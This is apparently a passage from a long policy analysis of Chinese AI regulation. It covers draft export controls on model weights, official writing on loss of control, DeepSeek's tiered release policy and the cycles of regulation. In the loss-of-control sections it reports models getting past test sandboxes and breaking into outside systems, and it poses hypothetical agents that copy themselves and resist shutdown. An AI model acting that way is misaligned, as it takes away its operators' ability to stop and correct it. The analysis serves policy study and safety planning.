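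Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On the form, they state who will receive it, how the recipient will use it and how secret it is. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which according to ChinaTalk may refer to open release and to sharing code within a corporate group. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim registration system. Through the system, MOFCOM will see what Chinese companies are sending abroad before it decides what to license.

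In October, DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered before going ahead with open release and overseas licensing, which supports ChinaTalk's reading of the form. It is unclear which entry applied to them. Neither had a model on ChinaTalk's list of models above 2 trillion parameters, and no Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations. They may have registered because of a top-ten ranking, because of an entry on another technology such as agents, or to be safe.

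The two quick clearances are weak evidence of how closely officials examine a model. Registration is lighter than licensing and is mainly meant to collect information. Nobody outside MOFCOM knows how many companies have applied or whether any have had to wait. Officials also had good reason to publicise the two successes while developers were worried about the draft.

### One model, four routes abroad

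The draft's effect on a model depends heavily on how the developer offers it to foreigners. The table shows how the interim system and the draft appear to treat one example, an unpublished model with 2.4 trillion parameters, assuming officials count all of them. The model ranks outside every top ten and its training data included no core or important data, so it would need a licence only because of its size.

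| Route | What leaves China | Registration now | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access from servers in China | The model's answers | Apparently not needed | No licence |
| Open weights | The weights, for anyone to copy | Needed, judging by DeepSeek and MiniMax | Automatic licence; free of control once public |
| Licensing to a foreign cloud company | The weights, for one customer | Needed | Ordinary licence, which MOFCOM could refuse |
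| The developer's own servers abroad | The weights, still in the developer's hands | Unclear | Automatic licence available |

The controls do not cover API access because the customer receives only the model's output. In answers published with the announcement, MOFCOM's spokesperson said the controls also do not cover apps, web services or lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A developer could still need a licence to give model files or technical documents to an API customer.

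Many companies put servers near their foreign users to make a service faster. A customer in Brazil would otherwise get the same service from an API in Shanghai or São Paulo, but to run it in São Paulo, the developer must first copy the weights to servers there. This counts as an export even if the developer owns the servers and nobody else can open the files. MOFCOM proposes an automatic licence for such cases because it considers the risk relatively easy to control. It is less clear whether the interim triggers apply, since neither ownership nor control changes, but a parent company that authorises a foreign subsidiary to use the model might have to register.

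The foreign cloud company, by contrast, could run the model without the developer's help, so the developer would need an ordinary licence even if it kept all the intellectual property. This could affect companies such as Z.ai, which offers its products through Amazon Web Services, if they want to supply a large model whose weights are not yet public.

Open release has the widest reach of the four routes, yet it would receive an automatic licence, a process MOFCOM describes as close to immediate export on filing. The developer could therefore give the weights to everyone more easily than to one foreign company under contract. It could even publish the weights first and let the cloud company download them. This might be too expensive for a developer that makes its money from licensing, but one that already publishes its models could easily avoid the ordinary licence.

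The draft therefore encourages developers to publish their models' weights, although keeping them private gives a company more control over misuse. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. If that model meets one of the tests, Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to place it with a foreign cloud provider. A competitor with an equally powerful open model would have less trouble doing this.

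Developers also have an incentive to publish large models before the new catalogue takes effect, because technology already in the public domain is exempt. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 5 November, so the final rules should not apply to them. The unpublished training code could still need a licence.

Akin notes that MOFCOM has not released all the details of the automatic licence, and the final catalogue could attach conditions or leave out certain models. Automatic licensing is also available only for restricted technologies. If officials decided that a model fell under one of the prohibitions, its developer could not use an automatic licence to publish it for the first time.

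### Safety, retention or bargaining power

MOFCOM describes the AI entries mainly as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said non-state actors or malicious entities could use attack tools against critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The ministry also says the revision is routine and does not target any country.

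Many analysts see the draft as part of a contest over technology. Ryan Etzcorn of the consulting firm Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance". He thought Beijing was signalling that it would not be idle just because relations with the West had become steadier. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that the draft was a response to Western countries' efforts to assert sovereignty over AI and other key technologies.

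HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a commentary favourable to Beijing, argues that China used to worry about losing access to foreign technology but now has technology that others want. It says export controls would protect this technology and give China a counterweight to American restrictions on chips and equipment.

Safety is a good explanation for the bans on malicious code and on methods of making pathogens more dangerous, but a poor one for the entries on memory chips, training methods and gene-therapy platforms, which would be valuable to a competitor and of little use to someone planning an attack. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts and industry experts said such updates are partly meant to prevent the outflow of core technologies.

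The automatic licence for open weights counts against both explanations, since criminals and competitors can also get published weights. Officials may have accepted this because open release brings Chinese developers many foreign users. They may also care less about any one set of weights than about the companies, engineers and training methods that produce the next one. That would fit the Manus case, where the dispute was about who would own the company.

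It is harder to show that bargaining power is a motive, because a government can use a control as leverage even if it created the control for another reason. However, MOFCOM's promise of easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body China proposed in 2025, does suggest a diplomatic purpose. If safety were the only concern, a recipient's precautions should matter more than its membership of an organisation.

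ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi linked intellectual property protection directly to national security. An official who shares this view could see the loss of a training method and the spread of an attack tool as the same kind of problem.

The first licensing decisions would be better evidence of Beijing's motives than its official explanations. If MOFCOM let a cloud company in a friendly country have a model but refused it to an American company with equally good safeguards, safety would be a weak explanation. If Beijing reversed a refusal during trade talks, that would suggest bargaining. If the ministry routinely approved licences to use a model but blocked foreign purchases of the companies behind it, the aim would most likely be to keep the technology under Chinese control.

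## Loss of human control

MOFCOM says its export controls would help keep AI under human control. That could mean little more than keeping attack tools away from criminals. Other Chinese documents describe a different danger, called loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably stop it. Official texts have discussed this danger since 2024, in increasingly specific terms. But most of them advise developers or organise the government's own work. The standards that could create firm duties were still being prepared in early December 2026.

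### The official record

| Document or statement | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024 | Guidance |
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Plan for government bodies |
| Xi's remarks to the Politburo | April 2025 | Political instruction |
| Second version of the framework | September 2025 | Guidance |
| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI | Draft December 2024; issued September 2025 | Guidance |
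| Policy on AI agents from the CAC, NDRC and MIIT | May 2026 | Ministerial policy, with duties for developers |
| Third version of the framework | 14 September 2026 | Guidance |
| NDRC's planned safety standards | Announced 3 November 2026 | None yet |
| National standard on agent safety | Being drafted | Mandatory once in force |

The 2024 framework was the first of these documents to describe loss of control explicitly. It said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that a system's intelligence might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap, and it made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to CNA's *How China is preparing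 for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

The National Emergency Response Plan lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang and colleagues define AI catastrophes as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and they take the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering such events. The list only partly supports this reading, because earthquakes and epidemics can do harm on that scale but data security failures seldom kill anyone. AI's inclusion shows that officials want AI incidents monitored, but not how severe they expect those incidents to be. Such plans mainly guide how government bodies prepare, so this one probably creates no direct duty for developers.

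Ministries have kept repeating Xi's April 2025 call for early warning and emergency response. On 31 July 2026 an NDRC spokesman used almost the same words, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet, but he was describing something the government still intended to build.

The May 2026 policy on agents lists "operational loss of control" among the risks. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over decisions. CNCERT gave an example of this risk in March, during the OpenClaw episode, when it warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or a company's production data. This is a much more modest danger than a machine competing with humanity for power, but Chinese officials use the same term for both, so a promise to prevent loss of control may refer to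 either.

Version three of the framework puts more emphasis on agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it when supervising AI products. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the framework also includes, for the first time, a warning that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being switched off. Wen did not mention this warning in the published excerpts, so this detail is less certain.

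The NDRC's plan of 3 November could go further, because it would cover AI from development to use. Wang Ruomeng, the official who presented it, said that developers and operators must strengthen risk management and disclose dangers, incidents and security flaws. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, companies would get transition periods and detailed guidance, and each sector would have a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try things out under looser rules. Officials would review the rules regularly and update any that were out of date. The article describes the standards as among the most comprehensive yet for preventing loss of control. That may prove right, but Wang announced a programme of work, and reports of the briefing give neither a text nor a start date.

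The standard on agent safety is the most concrete item, because companies would have to follow it. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the world's first of its kind. It will probably matter most for agents that companies sell, though a broad definition could also include agents that developers use only internally.

### The four phases of an emergency

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any disaster into four phases, and TC260 adopted the same phases in its guidelines for generative AI. The guidelines also set four severity levels and sort incidents into ten categories taken from an existing national standard, GB/T 20986-2023. These categories cover incidents such as model tampering and hidden backdoors. TC260 therefore seems to have added AI to an ordinary cybersecurity framework, which fits with how briefly the guidelines deal with frontier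 risks.

To illustrate how the phases would work, suppose a Chinese company is running a new agent that escapes its assigned computers and starts copies of itself on rented servers.

1. Prevention and preparedness takes place before anything goes wrong. The company tests the agent for dangerous abilities, decides what it will do if it finds them, and agrees with the authorities on whom to call.
2. Monitoring and early warning should catch the first signs. The guidelines recommend automatic, real-time checks on what goes into a model and what comes out. Zhang and colleagues would add checks by the companies that rent out computing power, which could notice unexplained copies of a model running on their machines.
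3. Response and rescue begins once the escape is known. The company cuts off access to the agent, the server companies shut down the copies, and the authorities receive a report.
4. Recovery and reconstruction covers the investigation and the repairs. The company finds out how the agent got out, changes its safeguards and rehearses for the next incident.

A company would suspend a model that was already running in the third phase. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers then restrict both public and internal access to a critically dangerous model. This is their own recommendation, and they describe the guidelines as calling more generally for swift action. A company could also hold a model back in the first phase if tests showed it was too dangerous to launch.

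Officials would have different powers depending on where the model was. The CAC's powers cover public services, but an escape could easily start with a model that the developer uses only for research. In an emergency, officials would probably call the company and expect it to obey, regardless of the rules. Open weights are the hardest case because nobody can recall the copies. The state could order Chinese server companies to search for them, but it would need foreign help to reach copies abroad.

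A more basic weakness of suspension is that an order to switch the system off may come too late if the operators have lost control. Zhang and colleagues therefore focus mainly on the first two phases, an approach they compare to building codes that keep fires from starting. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to adopt frontier safety policies.

### Frontier safety policies

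In a frontier safety policy, a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model has certain dangerous abilities. For example, it might promise that if a model can copy itself to other computers without help, it will keep that model off the internet until new safeguards have passed a test. With such a policy, people who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree on what would count as evidence of it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 12 companies had one by December 2025.

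The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI brought the idea to China with their 2025 framework. Its red lines can lead to limits on release or further development, and its yellow lines give early warning. A developer whose model comes close to a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. The framework sets detailed thresholds for loss of control as well as misuse.

The framework also calls for developers to predict a model's abilities before they build it, using the known relationship between the size of a training run and the resulting model's performance. A developer that chose to adopt the framework could then act before a dangerous model exists.

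Chinese companies have been slower to act on such promises than to sign them. The safety commitments that DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed in December 2024 closely resemble international pledges made at a summit in Seoul that May (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). The Seoul pledges include a promise not to develop a model if the developer cannot keep its risks below set limits. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul pledges, but according to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three had published the safety framework it had promised, and several non-Chinese signatories had not either.

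The record on testing is similar. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of the 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies, or about 31. Many of the others may have been small models that hardly needed such tests. DeepSeek's V3.2 was a stronger model, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company released it in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests. DeepSeek may still have run some privately, as it reportedly did with other models.

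### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a summary of its own policy on 3 December 2026. It covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. In each area the company will compare a new model with other models and place it at one of three levels. The table is based on ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for release |
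|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Online service and public weights both allowed |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's best | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval; for public weights, also a test without guardrails and possibly a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the world's best | Red-line analysis; no public weights unless the company can show and record an adequate safety margin |

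Approval for the website or API does not cover publishing the weights. DeepSeek will also test models intended for download with the protections of its online service switched off, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Those protections stay on DeepSeek's servers when somebody downloads the model. If a model at the third level fails, the company can delay it, replace it with another version or reduce some of its abilities, Inc. Russia reports.

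The levels are relative to other models, so a model's level can change even if the model doesn't. For example, if the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the world's best model scores 80, a new DeepSeek model that scores 85 is at L3, and its weights stay private unless the company can demonstrate a safety margin. If a competitor publishes an open-weight model that scores 90 six months later, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 because it is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model. The company may then publish it without having made it any safer.

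A reasonable argument for this is that once a more dangerous model is freely available, publishing a weaker one may add little to the danger. The argument is stronger for misuse, where an attacker will pick the best tool, than for loss of control, where each additional system that its operators cannot stop adds another hazard. Following it would also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Moonshot's promise about cyber abilities has much the same flaw, because it depends on where the world's frontier is.

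The red lines are a matter of judgement, and DeepSeek says they rest mainly on the views of safety experts and on an international discussion that is still developing. An internal ethics committee approves models at the second level, according to Inc. Russia, and the safety margin at the third level needs only internal records. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether the company has applied its policy strictly. The policy is also voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to stop development if safeguards were inadequate, and DeepSeek could weaken its conditions just as easily.

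The reported levels also deal with release, but a model can get out of control before its developer releases it. Keeping the weights private helps in one way, because the developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own machines.

DeepSeek's policy is a company decision, so it does not count as state intervention. It came a month after the NDRC announced its standards, and DeepSeek may have wanted a policy in place before officials wrote one for it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may also have influenced the policy. The code also deals with "systemic risk", and its four categories are nearly identical to DeepSeek's, though it adds radiological and nuclear weapons. Both explanations are compatible with real concern about the models. Exame notes that the company has not closed any particular model so far, and how much DeepSeek gives up by following the policy will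 become clear with its first L3 model.

If Beijing later wanted to limit open release on safety grounds, it could adopt these levels as compulsory. Chinese AI rules have often begun as nonbinding guidance and become binding later, according to research that Zhang and colleagues review. Officials would probably need to set fixed limits instead of comparing a model with others, since they would not want a foreign company's release to determine what a Chinese company may publish.

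### Models that left their test environments

In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a sandbox, a closed test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. There is less evidence that Chinese models resist shutdown. The warning that Actualno attributes to the new framework concerns what powerful models might do, not a particular test.

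The closest thing to an official response came on 1 September from Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official. She said that some frontier models had bypassed sandboxes during safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. She referred to incidents at several technology giants, and her description is closer to the American cases of that summer, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into the model library Hugging Face in July, than to Kimi K3. The timing would fit Kimi K3, but the reports of her remarks do not name Moonshot.

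Even if officials raised the British test with Moonshot in private, the company still released K3.1 Pro in November. The test was a mild case, since professionals were testing the model for exactly this behaviour. It took place in a foreign laboratory, and Beijing might hesitate to act against a Chinese model on the basis of a British agency's finding. Wang complained in the same remarks that some countries use misleading test reports to discredit other countries' AI.

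### Does Beijing believe in catastrophe?

One reading of this record is that China's leaders consider an AI catastrophe a real possibility. They have put AI into the national emergency plan, a domestic document and so an unlikely place for a message to foreigners. The loss-of-control passage appeared in September 2024, almost two years before the American incidents made the subject popular. Xi raised emergency response with the Politburo, and the experts closest to the government are openly worried. Singer and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that China was discussing catastrophic risks more concretely.

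According to the other reading, the language mostly serves diplomacy and ordinary security, and the foreign ministry's statements offer some support for this. On 14 September 2026, after leading figures in American AI had called for slower progress, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering". The next day he called for safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and said the United Nations should lead the effort, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The two statements are consistent if Beijing accepts the danger but rejects an American answer to it. They also show that the subject is useful to a government that wants a larger role in writing global rules and that agreed in September to a channel with Washington on AI incidents.

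State media were blunter, with Global Times calling Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook" directed at China and China Daily describing the American calls as a coordinated attempt to preserve US dominance. Editorial writers who feared uncontrollable AI might have welcomed a slowdown and argued about the terms.

Officials also tend to mention loss of control alongside more familiar problems. In July 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC named five priorities for AI. Safety came last, and under it he mentioned the risks of data misuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%，「十五五」強化模型、算力等關鍵技術攻關* (2026), though he added that humans should remain in control of AI. In November he cited the year's safety incidents as a reason for international cooperation and pointed out that a Chinese model had helped deal with one of them, Sina reported. He probably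 meant Hugging Face's use of a Z.ai model to investigate the July break-in. At the same briefing he celebrated more than 56,000 smart factories and promised to extend the use of AI, according to ITHome.

The security services are concerned with what an adversary could do with a model that works as intended. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called in September for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. CNA adds that he singled out American models, including Mythos, as a danger to China's critical infrastructure. Cowhig's *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026) goes further than most and dismisses talk of doomsday as a distraction. Cowhig thinks Chinese leaders are more interested in how AI can help build a country guided by Xi's ideas. This is the opinion of a translator of Chinese policy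 texts, but it fits the order of the NDRC's priorities reasonably well.

The evidence that Chinese officials believe in the risk of losing control consists mainly of their statements, and those who repeat Xi's phrases may only be showing that they know them. But diplomacy alone does not easily explain the emergency plan and the mandatory standard, which both involve domestic work that few foreigners will notice. The truth probably lies between sincere belief and diplomacy. Chinese officials seem to regard loss of control as a possible accident that good engineering and supervision can prevent, and so as a reason to write standards while development continues. Tse similarly says that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ on how to frame and rank them.

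This position could still lead to a delay. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. But the worry then was largely about what chatbots would tell the public, and the state lost little by waiting. If China held back a frontier model in 2026 because it might escape, it would lose far more ground in its competition with the United States.

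### An incident that would tell the readings apart

Many serious incidents would be weak evidence of what the leadership believes. If a Chinese AI agent shut down hospitals across a province, officials would intervene whatever the leadership believed, because any government would. If a model escaped from an American laboratory, Beijing could condemn the escape without giving anything up.

An escape that did no ordinary harm would be more informative. Suppose an unreleased Chinese model copied itself to outside computers during training and kept restarting after engineers tried to shut it down. It damaged nothing, leaked no secrets and produced no political content, and the engineers eventually removed every copy. Officials who saw this as a security failure would have the company fix its sandbox, perhaps punish a manager, and let training continue. Officials who feared a catastrophe would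 worry that the next model might be harder to stop, and would want other developers to pause similar work until someone understood the cause, even if American companies carried on.

The length of the pause and the number of companies it covered would be the best evidence of whether the government feared the technology itself. A one-week pause at one company would be normal for an investigation, but a pause of several months at every leading developer would be hard to explain any other way.

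Outsiders might never hear of a loss-of-control incident, since both the company and the state would have reasons to hide it. They could look for indirect signs, such as several developers postponing their next models at the same time when chips are not in short supply, or server companies starting to search their machines for unauthorised copies of a model. Any one of these signs could have another cause, so it would be weak evidence alone.

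The two sets of planned standards may provide evidence sooner of whether the government fears a catastrophe. Ordinary security concerns would be enough to explain standards that apply only to products customers can use. The case for such fear would be much stronger if the standards also required developers to test unreleased models for self-copying or resistance to shutdown, and specified a test result that would require training to stop.

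## Why Beijing tightens and loosens

Chinese officials have worried about AI for years, but their willingness to restrict companies has varied widely. In 2021 they nearly wiped out a tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. Two years later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) dropped many of its requirements for chatbot developers within three months of proposing them. In the meantime, the economy had weakened and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind in AI. Both changes probably made the state more lenient.

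### Four periods since 2017

A 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment divides Chinese AI policy into four periods. It argues that Chinese leaders promote technology when they think China is behind and reassert control when they feel strong. Economic growth also encourages tighter control, because a healthy economy can absorb the cost of strict rules.

| Period | Economic indicators | How leaders saw China's position in AI | Policy |
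|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year; China's share of world equity funding for AI start-ups up from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017 | Catching up | Heavy investment and little regulation, led by MOST |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields, such as facial recognition | Campaign against internet companies; CAC rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
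| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer rules and more influence for the NDRC |
| Early 2025 onwards | Venture capital for AI start-ups down by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Promotion of AI alongside new controls |

The study treats the latest period as unusual because China is strong in AI while its economy is weak. But the two factors had already diverged in the first period, when the economy was growing steadily and leaders still thought China was behind in AI. Policy was lax then, so strong growth alone does not lead to strict rules. The crackdown also began in the year growth fell to 2.3 per cent, before it rose to 8.4 per cent. Officials may have expected the recovery, but outsiders can't observe expectations as easily as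 growth.

Technological confidence fits the four periods better, but four is a small sample, and the researchers drew the boundaries in hindsight. The crackdown also had other causes, including Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality and the Party's focus on political control around its centenary in 2021. Censorship continued even when policy was otherwise relaxed. In April 2018, for example, Chinese app stores temporarily removed the news app Toutiao over inappropriate content (legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

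Events since the study give it some support. Growth stayed weak in 2026, yet the CAC and four other agencies issued the rules on human-like AI in April, and MOFCOM proposed its export controls in October. But many of these measures were narrow. For example, ByteDance pointed users to a separate companion app when it announced the end of custom personas in its chatbot Doubao, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Weak growth may limit the scope of new rules more than their number.

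The NDRC advocates for economic growth within the government. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the NDRC gained influence over AI policy after 2022, partly through reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. An agency that wants a broad restriction may therefore have to justify its economic cost before publishing it. The CAC kept control of content policy, which may be why the economy affects that policy less.

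### The campaign against internet companies

The 2020–2022 crackdown is the clearest precedent for a sudden change of direction. On 2 November 2020 four financial regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to put up at least 30 per cent of the money for any loan they made jointly with a bank. The next day the authorities suspended Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history. The draft suggests that, besides reacting to Jack Ma's criticism of the government, regulators worried that companies like Ant could profit from loans while banks carried most of the risk.

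About a week later the competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), published draft antitrust guidelines for online platforms. Zhang argues that the whole bureaucracy learned from the two drafts what the leadership wanted. Chinese agencies tend to act early on such signals to show their loyalty, and regulators of banking, data security and education soon joined in.

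Regulators acted against companies for different reasons. SAMR fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi days after its New York listing in mid-2021, and fined it about $1.2 billion a year later. In tutoring and games, officials were concerned about children. They banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects and limited under-18s to one hour of online games a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

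The campaign wiped more than $1 trillion off the market value of Chinese technology companies and discouraged investors and new consumer businesses. The campaign's share of the wider economic damage is hard to determine, because Zhang also blames the government's handling of Covid-19 and its intervention in the property market for the loss of confidence.

No single announcement ended the campaign. By 2023 the leadership badly needed investment and jobs, and ChatGPT had given it a reason to want strong technology companies. The state had also achieved much of what it wanted. State entities had taken board seats at some companies, and new competition rules let regulators limit a platform's power in advance. Jernite and colleagues see this mixture as one reason Chinese technology companies dominate the stock market less than American ones do.

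Regulators became more active again in 2026. In *'Not a crackdown'*, Chen (2026) reported in June that observers saw an end to the years of restraint but expected more neutral enforcement than in 2021. The authorities later fined the travel company Trip.com 5.2 billion yuan, about $776 million, over a monopoly in hotel bookings. They then began investigating four other travel businesses, including units of Alibaba and Meituan, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Meituan units in trouble?*. SAMR had opened 3,104 cases involving online platforms in 2025, according to Fakti's *China launches investigation into Alibaba units*.

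So far this enforcement concerns prices, fees and competition, not AI models. While Alibaba's travel unit was under investigation, the company was expected to lead a $300 million investment in an AI training and benchmarking start-up. But investors remain nervous. The Business Times' *China tech* reports that the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 5 per cent on 22 October, its worst day of 2026, after SAMR summoned e-commerce platforms to a meeting on product quality and consumer protection. Chinese leaders can see from that fall how expensive a real crackdown might be.

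### Could AI companies be next?

AI companies could provoke a similar campaign if they became powerful enough, but most are far from that powerful. Ant handled much of the country's borrowing and payments, whereas Zhipu was worth a little over $6 billion when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Power in the industry is also fairly dispersed. Jernite and colleagues estimate that companies with major stakes in AI, including private ones such as ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, account for about 23 per cent of the value of the Chinese stock market, compared with roughly 38 per cent in the United States.

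ByteDance is a more plausible target because it owns both a popular chatbot and one of the country's main video apps. If its AI agents began deciding where hundreds of millions of people shopped or borrowed money, officials would have many of the worries they once had about Ant and Alibaba.

They could address these worries without restricting the model, for example by making the agent treat rival shops fairly. Some officials in 2021 may even have wanted to help AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Angela Zhang's argument that China used the crackdown to push big technology companies towards AI and other core technologies. The risk for a frontier model would be mostly indirect. A blocked listing or a large fine could leave its developer without enough money to train its next model.

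### How the CAC softened its 2023 rules

The rules on generative AI moved in the opposite direction. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft alone in April 2023, and seven agencies issued the final text in July. The table compares the draft, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, with the final measures from the CAC.

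| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Article 2) | Services to the mainland public; research and internal use exempt (Article 2) |
| Security assessment | Before any public service (Article 6) | Only for services that could sway or mobilise public opinion (Article 17) |
| Accuracy of answers | Must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Article 4) |
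| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Effective measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
| Forbidden answers | Filter them, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means (Article 15) | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline (Article 14) |
| Misconduct by users | Suspend or end service for illegal or unethical conduct (Article 19) | Act only against illegal conduct, with a warning or limited functions as options (Article 14) |
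| Profiling of users | Banned (Article 11) | No specific ban |
| Overreliance and addiction | Prevent among all users (Article 10) | Prevent among minors (Article 10) |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Article 20) | No amount given (Article 21) |

The change on training data probably mattered most. No company can guarantee that everything in a huge collection of web pages is true, but it can show that it tried to improve the collection. Zhang describes the change as a move from strict liability towards a test of negligence. The change of scope may have been smaller than it looks in English. The final text removed an ambiguity in the Chinese draft, which can also be read as covering research and development only when they lead to a public service.

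The CAC gave up much less on politics. Chatbots still had to uphold core socialist values, and the final rules added a ban on content that harms the nation's image. The only notable political concession was dropping a vague ban on content that might disrupt economic or social order. A new Article 20 let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they broke the rules, which helped domestic developers by keeping competitors out.

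The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times report, states that the draft required training data to reflect core socialist values, but in the translated text that requirement applied to the model's answers. The distinction matters because the rule on answers survived.

Several groups pushed for the changes. Scholars held discussions and published proposed amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied privately. The NDRC was the second agency to sign the final text, after the CAC, which the Carnegie Endowment takes as a sign of the NDRC's growing influence. The study also suggests that officials may have become less worried about chatbots over the next two years because a chatbot's mistake about Tiananmen reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

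Some concessions were temporary. In 2023 the CAC narrowed the clause on overreliance and addiction so that it covered only minors, but the 2026 measures on human-like AI treat emotional dependence as a separate category of risk, according to a blog at the University of Cologne. By then, Chinese companies had popular companion chatbots for officials to regulate. Developers therefore can't assume that a requirement officials remove from a draft is gone for good.

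### Zhang's explanation of leniency

Zhang argues that the 2023 rules were part of a deliberately lenient policy. In her account, the Chinese state regulates AI companies, but its funds also invest in them, its public bodies give them data, and its ministries and cities buy their products. A strict regulator would therefore reduce the value of the state's own investments and delay systems that other officials want to use.

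She also argues that Chinese AI rules work partly as signals. When seven agencies call for a "tolerant and cautious" approach, courts and local officials understand that they should not be harsh. The early approvals fit this argument. The CAC cleared its first 11 companies two weeks after the rules took effect in August 2023, and had cleared more than 40 models and related applications by January 2024.

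She describes leniency as one phase of a cycle in which officials let an industry grow, suddenly become strict and then relax again, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. She warns that weak precautions could allow a serious accident, and that the government often reacts to problems late and forcefully. A lenient period could therefore end in harsher restrictions than steady regulation would have produced.

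Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, dispute parts of this account. They find that the state usually holds only a minority stake in private AI companies and leaves daily business to managers. Contracts also limit what companies can do with government data, and many companies prefer other sources. Much of Zhang's evidence for the state as supplier comes from facial recognition, where police and other public data were valuable. Makers of large language models rely much more on text from the internet.

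Even a small stake in a company can give the state influence. Cheng and Lim describe board seats and preferred shares that let the state shape a company's strategy. Officials could use these powers to delay a model without issuing an order, so the published rules may make the state look more lenient than it is.

The state also does not act as a single investor. A city that has funded a developer loses money if the developer's model is late, but the CAC is responsible for what chatbots tell the public. A city government's shares in a developer therefore give the CAC little reason to overlook a political failure.

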